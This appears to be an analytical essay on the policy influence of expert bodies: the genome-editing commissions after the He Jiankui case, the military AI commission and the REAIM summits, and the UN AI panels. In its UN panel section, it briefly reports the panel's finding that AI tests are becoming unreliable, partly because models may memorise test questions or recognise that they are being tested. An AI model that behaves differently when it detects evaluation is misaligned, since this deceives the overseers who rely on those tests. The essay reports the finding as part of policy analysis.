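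The enzyme may cut in the wrong place. An edit may also reach only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can test a few cells, but the rest may be different. A mistake could harm a child who never agreed to the risk, and then that child's descendants. Many people also feared that parents would move from preventing disease to choosing traits, and that this would revive eugenics. The medical need was small compared with these risks, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and a healthy one implanted.

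### What experts had advised by 2017

In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University published the first report of editing human embryos, using embryos that could not have become babies. That December, American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organising committee declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved safety questions and there was broad social agreement. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases under strict oversight, but it did not recommend starting them or call for a ban.

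At about that time, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, started recruiting couples in which the man had HIV. Hoping to make their children resistant to the virus, he edited the CCR5 gene in their embryos, which produces a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The edits had little medical purpose, because clinics can already wash sperm so that fathers with HIV do not pass on the virus.

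The Chinese government's 2003 guidelines on embryo research prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing, such as He's, but as Zou and colleagues point out, they set no specific punishment. A court therefore convicted him in December 2019 of practising medicine without a licence and sentenced him to three years in prison. Chinese investigators also found that he had forged his ethics approval. Clearer advice would probably not have stopped him, since he was already hiding his work from people who would have objected.

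### Two bodies with different mandates

According to the International Science Council, many of the groups that condemned He Jiankui also asked for guidance on judging possible clinical uses. Two American academies and Britain's Royal Society responded by convening the International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing, chaired by the geneticists Kay Davies and Richard Lifton. No government had asked them to. Mezher (2019) reports in *WHO Launches Registry for Gene Editing Studies* that the World Health Organization (WHO) had already set up an advisory committee in December 2018. WHO works with every health ministry, so its committee had a more direct route to governments than the commission did.

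| | International Commission | WHO committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 18, from 10 countries | 18 |
| Subject | Heritable editing | All human genome editing |
| Task | Describe a path from research to clinical use, in case society accepts such use | Propose standards for governing the technology |
| Reported | September 2020 | July 2021 |
| Main proposals | Criteria for any first use, and an international panel to follow the science | A global registry of studies, and a way to report suspect research |

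According to Lowry's *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance* (2021), the WHO committee drew partly on the commission's report. The two bodies therefore did not reach their conclusions entirely independently.

The commissioners' first condition was that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. No technology met that condition, as the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020) announced. Each country should also hold an extensive public debate before deciding. If a country still wanted to go ahead, its first uses would have to meet four criteria:

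- the disease is serious and has a single gene as its cause
- the edit replaces the harmful variant with a common, harmless one
- nobody edits and implants embryos that would have been free of the disease anyway
- the parents have no other way, or almost none, to have an unaffected child who is genetically theirs

The commissioners defined "almost none" as at most a quarter of a couple's embryos being likely to be unaffected. These couples would qualify if they had already tried embryo testing without success. Parents who each carry one copy of a cystic fibrosis variant would not qualify, because a child must inherit both copies to fall ill and about three quarters of their embryos are unaffected. The very few couples in which both parents have the disease would qualify, because all their embryos will have it.

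He Jiankui's project would have failed all four criteria. HIV infection is not a genetic disease, his edits did not copy a common variant, the embryos had no disease to correct, and the parents had other options. An international body would need to discuss any later move to new kinds of use.

The WHO committee was more concerned with people who ignore criteria. WHO opened its registry in August 2019, while the committee was still working. In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the committee recommended a confidential way to report unethical or unsafe research. The He case shows why a registry and confidential reporting might help. A journalist exposed the project partly by finding it in a Chinese trial registry, but He had registered it only on 8 November 2018, too late to prevent the birth. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not raised a public alarm. The committee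 accepted that openness would not necessarily stop unprincipled scientists, according to Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021).

### China after the scandal

Most countries with a position on heritable editing had taken that position before either body published its report. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, written by critics of the technology, reports that 29 states had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that prohibits heritable editing.

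China did pass two relevant laws in 2020. In May, four months before the commission reported, its legislature added an article on research with human genes and embryos to the Civil Code. In December it made implanting edited embryos a crime. Lawmakers could have read the commission's report by then, but they banned the practice outright and included none of the report's criteria. The scandal explains both laws much better than the report does. Chinese scholars published fewer than 10 articles on the ethics and regulation of human genome editing in 2015 and 205 in 2019, when the justice ministry also funded five research projects on the subject.

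Earlier expert advice added to the scandal, though. He's announcement outraged scientists partly because they had publicly agreed three years earlier that nobody should do this yet. The public would probably have been shocked anyway.

The best evidence that experts influenced China is a set of guidelines that a national ethics committee issued in July 2024. They call clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not allowed" for now. They would let the government consider such research only once people understand and have weighed the risks, benefits and alternatives, scientists have resolved safety and effectiveness, and there is broad social consensus, and then only under strict supervision. The organisers of the 2015 summit had set the same conditions in much the same words. The Chinese Academy of Sciences helped organise that summit, so the wording plausibly reached the committee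 through the academy. But the guidelines borrow from the 2015 summit, and little in them had to come from the reports of 2020 and 2021.

### Britain and the United States

Neither report shaped British law. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, amended in 2008, clinics may not implant embryos with altered nuclear DNA, though the national regulator can license laboratory research on embryos for up to 14 days. In 2019 the president of the Academy of Medical Sciences said that clinical use "should remain prohibited" (Academy of Medical Sciences' *President's reaction*), endorsing a rule that Parliament had made long before.

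The US Congress has blocked heritable editing since December 2015 through a clause in its annual spending laws. Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock in the way of genetically editing* noted that the clause came just after the Washington summit, but House members had already put a version into a spending bill that June, so the summit did not inspire it. The sponsor was Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican. Charlotte Lozier Institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* welcomed the measure as the only new pro-life one in that bill. Opposition to abortion and embryo research explains the clause better than expert advice on genome editing does.

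In the 2024 text of the clause, republished by ERLC (2024), a Southern Baptist policy group, Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even to acknowledge an application for edited embryos and treats any such application as never received. A company that applies to the FDA to test a drug on people may normally begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, so a simple ban on reviewing applications for edited embryos could have let trials start by default.

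The clause nearly lapsed in 2019, when House members drafted a spending bill without it. The full appropriations committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June (Wagner, in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*). The scandal over He Jiankui's announcement six months earlier may have helped save the clause, but the commission's report could not have, because the commission had not yet held its first meeting.

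### South Africa's guidelines

South Africa came closest to opening a path to clinical use. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council adopted guidelines for research on heritable editing that anticipated eventual trials. Researchers would have needed a compelling medical reason, a minister's permission, the parents' consent and a plan to monitor the children over the long term.

These guidelines did not follow the commission's criteria. They covered genetic disease and also immunity to life-threatening infections, a purpose that He Jiankui had pursued and the commission had excluded from first uses. The council had a local reason to include immunity. Nearly one in five South African adults under 50 has HIV, and in a 2022 public consultation almost all participants supported editing for immunity to HIV and tuberculosis if it proved safe.

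Critics objected that the guidelines would lead to modified babies without adequate safeguards and that heritable editing was already illegal. In November 2024 the council's chairperson agreed that it was illegal, and by July 2025 the council had repealed the guidelines and replaced them with a short note promising wider consultation. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, blame the repeal on critics who treated planning for possible heritable editing as permission for it. They also accept that the council weakened its position by consulting only research ethics committees.

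The legal dispute is over a 2003 South African law against manipulating genetic material "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". The critics think the words about cloning limit only part of the ban. Thaldar and colleagues answer that this reading would also outlaw DNA sequencing and in vitro fertilisation, which are routine. They are defending their own earlier work, but the argument is strong. Some of the critics had themselves reported in 2020 that South Africa had no relevant law.

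Three of the most prominent critics had served on the international bodies, Françoise Baylis and Jantina de Vries on the WHO committee and Michèle Ramsay on the International Commission. The repeal is therefore the best evidence that the two bodies affected a state's rules after 2021, although the influence was indirect. Membership probably gave the critics' objections more authority, but they relied more on South African law than on either report, and Baylis had opposed heritable editing for years.

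### Startups and new calls for a moratorium

American entrepreneurs began raising money for embryo editing even though the FDA could not approve a trial. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) suggests that Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company, started work around the end of 2023. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced Manhattan Project, a company later renamed Manhattan Genomics. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". A third company, Preventive, appeared that autumn with money from technology investors.

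Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics soon shut down because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that opposes heritable editing. No regulator had to close them. In March 2026 Tie founded Origin Genomics, which plans to correct genes for severe inherited diseases. The Center reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) that Tie hopes to get around the federal ban through state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. That looks difficult because these laws generally cover treatments that have passed an early safety trial, and the FDA cannot accept an application for a trial of heritable editing. The practice was still banned in September 2026, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*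 (2026).

The science has also improved. In June 2026 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University reported editing human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In response, Knoepfler (2026) called for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*.

Three organisations in cell and gene therapy had already asked for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 (Foong 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). One of them, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that edit the cells of existing patients and could suffer if another edited baby turned the public against the field. That interest does not make their reasons wrong, and *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt 2026) gives three: little medical need,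 unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. The first is the hardest for the startups to answer, because better tools will not increase the number of couples who have no alternative.

### Did the criteria signal permission?

Some critics think the experts helped create this situation. They argue that when a commission describes how a first use could be acceptable, it moves the discussion from whether to edit embryos to how, before the public has decided whether to do it at all. The Geneva Statement complained of "a small but vocal group" of scientists and bioethicists who wanted to go ahead.

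Some evidence suggests that expert bodies made heritable editing more acceptable. He Jiankui reportedly cited the 2017 report of the US National Academies in support of his project to create gene-edited babies. Days after he announced the births in 2018, the organisers of the second international summit condemned the project but also said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials, which an international commission then drew up. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

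The commissioners replied that their task was to prepare a framework "should society conclude" that using the technology was acceptable, not to decide whether anyone should use it (National Academies, *Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 2020). They left that decision to each country and advised against any use for the time being. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries had called in *Nature* for a temporary moratorium (*Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, 2019), and Yeager's *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing* lists all three academies that sponsored the commission among its supporters.

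The reply is accurate about the mandate but does not fully answer the objection. A company can quote the criteria and leave out the conditions, and a commission told to design a pathway cannot easily conclude that none should exist. Origin Genomics describes itself in similar terms, as a responsible company that will treat only severe inherited disease under ethical oversight.

The evidence that the criteria changed what anyone did is much weaker. He Jiankui could not have read the 2017 report as covering his project without ignoring most of it, and he would not have needed to forge his approval if he had believed he had permission. No state is known to have legalised heritable editing in the six years since the commission reported, and South Africa's guidelines departed from its criteria on the most controversial point. Investors had other reasons to fund companies in this field, including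 better editing tools and an American administration that favours deregulation and fertility treatment. The same companies would probably have appeared without the 2020 report, though with somewhat different wording in their announcements.

Campaigners made the same accusation against the 2019 call for a moratorium. GMWatch's *Scientists call for moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019) quotes a civil society group that saw the call as an attempt to prepare the public for modified babies, because the signatories had not asked for a permanent ban. If even a moratorium counts as permission, so does any advice that leaves the question open, and the critics' underlying disagreement with the commissioners is about whether heritable editing could ever be acceptable.

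## The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain

The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. Armed forces were already using AI by then, whereas no state is known to allow heritable genome editing. The commission reported in September 2025 and presented its advice at the third summit, in Spain, in February 2026. That summit's final document repeats some of the commission's advice on testing and record-keeping, but it does not mention nuclear weapons, on which the commission had asked for a binding rule. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document.

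### Members and sponsors

The Dutch foreign ministry gave the secretariat to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which had also run the cyber commission. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission. Most of the 17 other commissioners were academics, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two of them, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, had campaigned against autonomous weapons for years. Another, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, had worked on the Pentagon's policy for developing such weapons. With these members, the commission was unlikely to agree on a ban.

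GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) thanks the British, Kenyan, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Spanish ministries that commented on its drafts. All six countries later endorsed the document from the Spanish summit. The list includes no ministry from the United States, China or Russia. The commission had American and Chinese members, but apparently neither country had a government department that had helped shape the text and might therefore want to defend it.

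### Responsibility by design

Public arguments about military AI often concern whether a person approved the decision to fire. The commissioners thought that this approval often came too late to prevent a mistake, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

Suppose an army buys software that picks out military vehicles in drone video. The developers trained it on desert footage, but the army uses it over farmland, where it mistakes grain trucks for missile launchers. An officer with thirty seconds to approve each strike will probably miss the error. Under "responsibility by design", the developers and the army would try to prevent such errors earlier. They would write down where the software is meant to work, test it there, and ask officers what they need from it. They would also keep a log of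 design choices, outputs and human interventions, so that investigators could find out who decided what.

The commissioners did not ask for a person to approve every shot, noting that armed forces already have weapons that work with little or no human oversight and that the need for oversight depends on the task. But they insisted that people remain responsible for all critical decisions, a requirement that is hard to apply. One of the report's guiding principles places "ultimate responsibility" on human operators, while another passage warns against leaving end users to deal with flaws they cannot fix. Blaming only the officer in the example would ignore the people who chose the training data and those who sent the software to the wrong place.

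The commission proposes mapping everyone's role in advance, so that responsibility is shared but traceable. This works better for soldiers and officials than for companies because, as the commissioners acknowledged, international law does not hold companies directly liable.

### Nuclear command and AI incidents

The commission also recommended that states agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control. It added that states could do this through national policy declarations or an international agreement. Policy declarations are not normally legally binding, so it is unclear how strong a commitment the commission wanted.

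Several nuclear powers had already accepted the principle. The United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. The "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM, 2024) from the second summit, held in Seoul, called for human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. That is broader than the commission's recommendation, which would be met even if a president ordered a launch because AI software had wrongly reported incoming missiles, since the president would still have made the decision. Only the legal form of the commission's proposal was new, and no treaty has followed.

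The commissioners wanted a second binding agreement, to prevent incidents involving military AI. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. After a series of accidents in the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union used it to set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. This model works well for conduct that others can see, such as whether a drone boat keeps its distance. It is less useful for the commissioners' demand that military AI function in stable, predictable ways, because a rival navy cannot see how the boat's software was tested.

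### The summit in A Coruña

The third summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. On the last day, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
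|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that this was the first REAIM document without either power. Russia, India and Israel are also missing from the list, but France, Britain and Pakistan, all nuclear-armed, are on it.

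In REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, the endorsing states "take note" of the commission's report, a phrase that expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN usage. But the document also draws on some of the report's content.

| Commission's report | *Pathways to Action* |
|---|---|
| Legal and ethical compliance "from the earliest stage of development" | A "responsible by design" approach "from the earliest planning stages" |
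| "Maintain comprehensive audit trails" across the lifecycle, and incident reporting | "Maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle", with incident reporting |
| Industry should "address design issues around human-machine interaction, user interfaces, and experiences" in "proactive ways" | Industry should "address design challenges around human-machine interaction and user interfaces proactively" |
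| Binding agreement on human control of nuclear use | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| Binding agreement to prevent AI incidents | Voluntary measures, such as "considering crisis-communication arrangements" |
| A permanent dialogue, starting from yearly REAIM meetings | A request that future hosts strengthen links with industry |
| A central network of experts | Regional centres and directories of contacts |

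States therefore kept the advice that a defence ministry can follow alone and at its own pace, and dropped or weakened the proposals that would have bound them to each other. They said less about nuclear weapons than the Seoul document had.

### Where the shared wording came from

HCSS, the commission's secretariat, claims in *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* that the document's mention of the report demonstrates the commission's "direct contribution to advancing policy action". The mention does prove that the drafters knew the report, and they almost certainly took the sentence about industry from it, since the two versions differ by only a few words.

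The other matches are weaker evidence. Engineers and defence ministries recommended audit trails and lifecycle testing before the commission did, and the commissioners cite a 2024 British defence directive on both points. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says it advised successive summit hosts (UNIDIR, 2026), and two of its researchers sat on the commission's advisory group, so both texts could have taken a phrase from UNIDIR. Spanish officials also commented on the commission's drafts, and some of the wording may have come from them.

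Without the commission, Spain would probably still have produced a document about testing, training and legal reviews, because the summit was meant to put the principles of 2023 and 2024 into practice. The section on industry might have been less detailed.

### The General Assembly and the autonomous-weapons talks

The commission had little to do with getting military AI onto the UN's agenda. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject in December 2024, with 159 votes in favour, nine months before the commission's report appeared. The resolution led the Secretary-General to ask for views, and the commission sent a general submission that it said "does not yet include concrete proposals". A second resolution followed the report, but the Netherlands and South Korea were already leading the effort and would probably have pursued it anyway. The summits contributed more. Izumi Nakamitsu,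 the UN's head of disarmament, recalled in *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission* (2025) that AI was still relatively new to many states at the time of the 2023 summit.

States have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, in a separate forum since 2014, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. A review conference in Geneva that November then had to decide whether to start negotiating.

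Most participants wanted binding rules. In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had asked for a strict negotiating mandate, and an Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

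Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft said states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument, leaving its legal force undecided. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account of the closed meeting are second-hand, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that states extended the talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules. Nakamitsu still called the result a "significant achievement". The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because states will now work on an instrument and not just on elements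 of one.

None of the commission's five core recommendations was a treaty on autonomous weapons, so this outcome was not a rejection of its advice. Where the report and the talks use the same language, the commissioners seem to have borrowed it from the talks. For example, they credit the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment" to the expert group's draft of May 2025. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, was a diplomat from the Netherlands, which sponsored the commission and so had a way to bring the commission's ideas into the talks. But the mandate agreed in November contains nothing distinctive from the report.

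### National doctrine

Armed forces may be the report's most important audience, but its influence on them is the hardest to see. The clearest link is Adam Hepworth, an Australian lieutenant colonel who sat on the advisory group. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) says his role gave the army "a seat at the table" in global AI governance, but does not say that Australia changed its doctrine. The documented influence is on the report itself, because the commissioners revised one of their lifecycle recommendations to reflect a paper that Hepworth had co-written.

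About fourteen months after publication, the report has affected the wording of one non-binding document, but states have not adopted its proposals for binding rules. It is too early to say whether armed forces will test or buy AI systems differently. Weapons programmes take years, and governments keep many of the relevant documents secret. A new rule requiring audit trails would be weak evidence of the report's influence, because a ministry could have copied it from the British directive. Better evidence would be a national rule that cites the report or adopts an unusual proposal from it, such as the "Military Readiness Assessment Methodology" for states to assess themselves and each other.

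### Military competition and a later opening

On a pessimistic reading, military competition overtook the commission before it finished its work. In 2023, governments could promise to use AI responsibly without giving up much. By the time the commissioners reported, AI was in use in wars in Europe and the Middle East, and governments worried about falling behind. An interviewee quoted by ThePrint at the Spanish summit said rapid progress makes it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States, which endorsed the first two summit documents, now largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls.

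Competition cannot be the whole explanation. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 document while at war with Russia, and Pakistan endorsed it although its rival India did not. The United States refused after a change of president, when the new administration was also leaving many international bodies unrelated to weapons. However, the document commits states to so little that Ukraine's endorsement is poor evidence of restraint. States are to share information only "where consistent with national security", and no one will check whether they follow the rest.

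The commission's defenders can argue that its text may be useful later, as the Palme Commission's was once Gorbachev took power. The 1972 naval agreement came after years of accidents, and a collision between two rivals' drones might make governments want rules for military AI. But the report has only a few paragraphs on the incidents agreement it proposes. They give only a purpose and a precedent, so diplomats would still have to write the rules. The advice on testing and documentation is much more detailed, and a defence ministry could copy parts of it into its contracts without waiting for a crisis.

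Any later use of the report would also need a forum to take it up. The commissioners hoped that yearly REAIM meetings would grow into a permanent forum, possibly within the UN. Three weeks after the summit in A Coruña, RSIS wrote that it was unclear whether there would be another.

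## The United Nations AI panels and the International AI Safety Report

By 2026, civilian AI had a permanent forum at the UN, while supporters of the military commission were still hoping for one. In 2024, governments had agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among states, and they later limited both to non-military uses. A separate group led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has published the International AI Safety Report since 2024.

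The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both provide assessments. A temporary UN advisory body had called for the UN panel. That body was closer to a commission because it recommended policy. By December 2026 all three had reported and governments had written many rules on AI, but it is hard to find much in those rules that came from any of the three.

### The advisory body's seven recommendations

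António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. The UN (2024) counted over 2,000 nominations for the body's 39 seats. The members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. Carme Artigas, until recently Spain's secretary of state for AI, co-chaired the body with James Manyika, a senior Google executive.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. Its members looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, had joined none. The members also discussed an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but thought lighter institutions were more practical unless the risks became more acute.

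Three days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The Assembly settled the details of the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Recommendation | Global Digital Compact | Resolution 79/325 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel on AI | Promised | Created, with a yearly report and optional briefs instead of quarterly digests | Adopted |
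| 2. Policy dialogue twice a year | Promised, with no set frequency | Created, but once a year for up to two days | Altered |
| 3. AI standards exchange | A call for standards bodies to collaborate | Nothing | Dropped |
| 4. Network of centres to build AI skills | Support for partnerships and existing UN programmes | Encouragement to UN agencies | Altered |
| 5. Global fund for AI | A request for voluntary financing options | Nothing | Altered |
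| 6. Framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Nothing | Altered |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | A request for a proposal for a digital technology office | Support for the panel from existing staff and resources | Altered |

Governments also changed the dialogue's purpose. The advisory body wanted states to use it to tell each other about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The resolution's list of seven subjects for the dialogue does not include incidents.

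Six of the seven recommendations survived in some form, but the advisory body deserves less credit than this suggests. The first draft of the Compact, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, already contained the panel, the dialogue, a fund and an office in April 2024, more than five months before the body's final report. In July 2023, before he set up the body, Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, and he named the IPCC as a possible model. France and Canada had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018.

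The advisory body did influence some of the wording of the UN's *Global Digital Compact*. Its interim report of December 2023 called for an institution to regularly assess "the future directions and implications of AI". The April draft of the Compact did not use this phrase, but the final text commits governments to assess "the future directions and implications of artificial intelligence systems". The phrase must have been added during the negotiations, almost certainly from the interim report. Without the advisory body, governments would probably still have created a panel, since the Secretary-General and several states already wanted one.

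The proposals that needed money made the least progress. In the April draft, governments would have told Guterres to establish a fund with a target of $100 million at its 2025 launch. By September they had reduced this to a request for options, as paragraph 63 in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* shows. Guterres sent them the options, and at a summit in India in February 2026 he asked for $3 billion, according to UN India. Later he was still promising recommendations for the fund, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported. The skills network has made more progress, and more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for it.

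### The dispute over independence

The negotiations on the panel, led by Costa Rica and Spain, took most of 2025. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, wanted governments to have a formal role. In February, its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) called for a structure like the IPCC's. Government representatives would form a plenary and elect a bureau, while independent scientists would write the reports. The two lead countries had instead suggested, in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), that a selection committee oversee nominations. The G77 "strongly" rejected this proposal in March.

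Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that richer states "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". They had a good argument, because governments with a say over a report can remove findings they dislike, as delegates did with the IPCC's emissions charts in 2014. The developing countries could answer that governments tend to ignore reports they had no part in. Poorer countries also have few of the leading AI companies and laboratories, so a government seat was one of the few ways they could influence what the panel studied.

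The March draft proposed two committees, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The May draft went furthest towards the developing countries' position. It would have created a "Plenary on AI" under the General Assembly, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) shows that the plenary had been removed by June.

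| Text | Who chooses the experts | Link to governments |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20, and the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | The elected advisers contribute to reports |
| 15 May | A committee, half from governments' nominees and half from the Secretary-General's | A plenary meets twice a year and comments on the work |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a list of 40, and the General Assembly appoints them | One discussion a year in the General Assembly |
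| 26 August (adopted) | The same, with "due consideration" for states' nominees | Up to two discussions a year |

The developing countries said they could not support the June draft, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) criticized the new way of appointing members for giving states too much control. The developing countries eventually won a second yearly discussion. The promise to consider states' nominees, which was missing from a July draft (UN, 2025), also returned. The richer states still largely won, since the developing countries got neither a plenary nor an elected bureau.

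In June, negotiators also added a rule that the yearly report must be "non-prescriptive". The panel can tell governments that safety tests are unreliable, for example, but cannot tell them to require better ones. The rule probably made an independent panel easier for governments to accept, but they can agree with its findings and do nothing, as they can with the IPCC's reports.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The UN reported that the European Union welcomed the outcome and stressed the panel's scientific independence, and that the G77 said it had shown "considerable flexibility".

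### The appointment vote and the panel's rules

Guterres chose 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years on 12 February 2026. The United States had let the resolution pass six months earlier but demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

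Britain's delegate urged the new members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, and to publish them. They needed to because the resolution barely covers these procedures. Governments set the IPCC's rules and approve its summaries, but no government approves the UN panel's text.

The panel also works much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July. AI changes too quickly for a six-year cycle to be much use. But as Oweke points out, long cycles give reviewers time to find mistakes, and the panel's shorter briefs will get less scrutiny than its yearly reports.

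States on both sides of the negotiations wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel. But Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry. The UN describes all the members as independent of any government, company or institution. They serve in an independent capacity, but such organizations still pay their salaries.

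The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two from the same organisation. Disclosure lets readers discount what an employee says about an employer, but it does not remove the conflict. The best argument for including company employees is that much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed, as a compromise, that each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties.

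### The preliminary report and the Geneva dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

According to Fudan University's summary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the panel found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that about three-quarters of the world's most powerful computing clusters are in the United States. It found that tests of AI models are becoming less reliable, partly because models may have memorised the questions or may recognise that someone is testing them. Its members were also concerned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little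 supervision, because many existing rules assume software that only answers questions.

They acknowledged gaps in the evidence, including the risk of chemical and biological misuse, the effects on jobs and how well governance tools work in practice. The last gap matters most to legislators, who may accept that AI is dangerous but still have no basis for choosing between two rules.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel defined AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design them or choose their objectives. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had referred to "human-defined objectives", and the EU's AI Act still describes a system that "is designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the panel's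 wording and lose sight of who is responsible. Salvaggio blames the wording on the influence of Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival.

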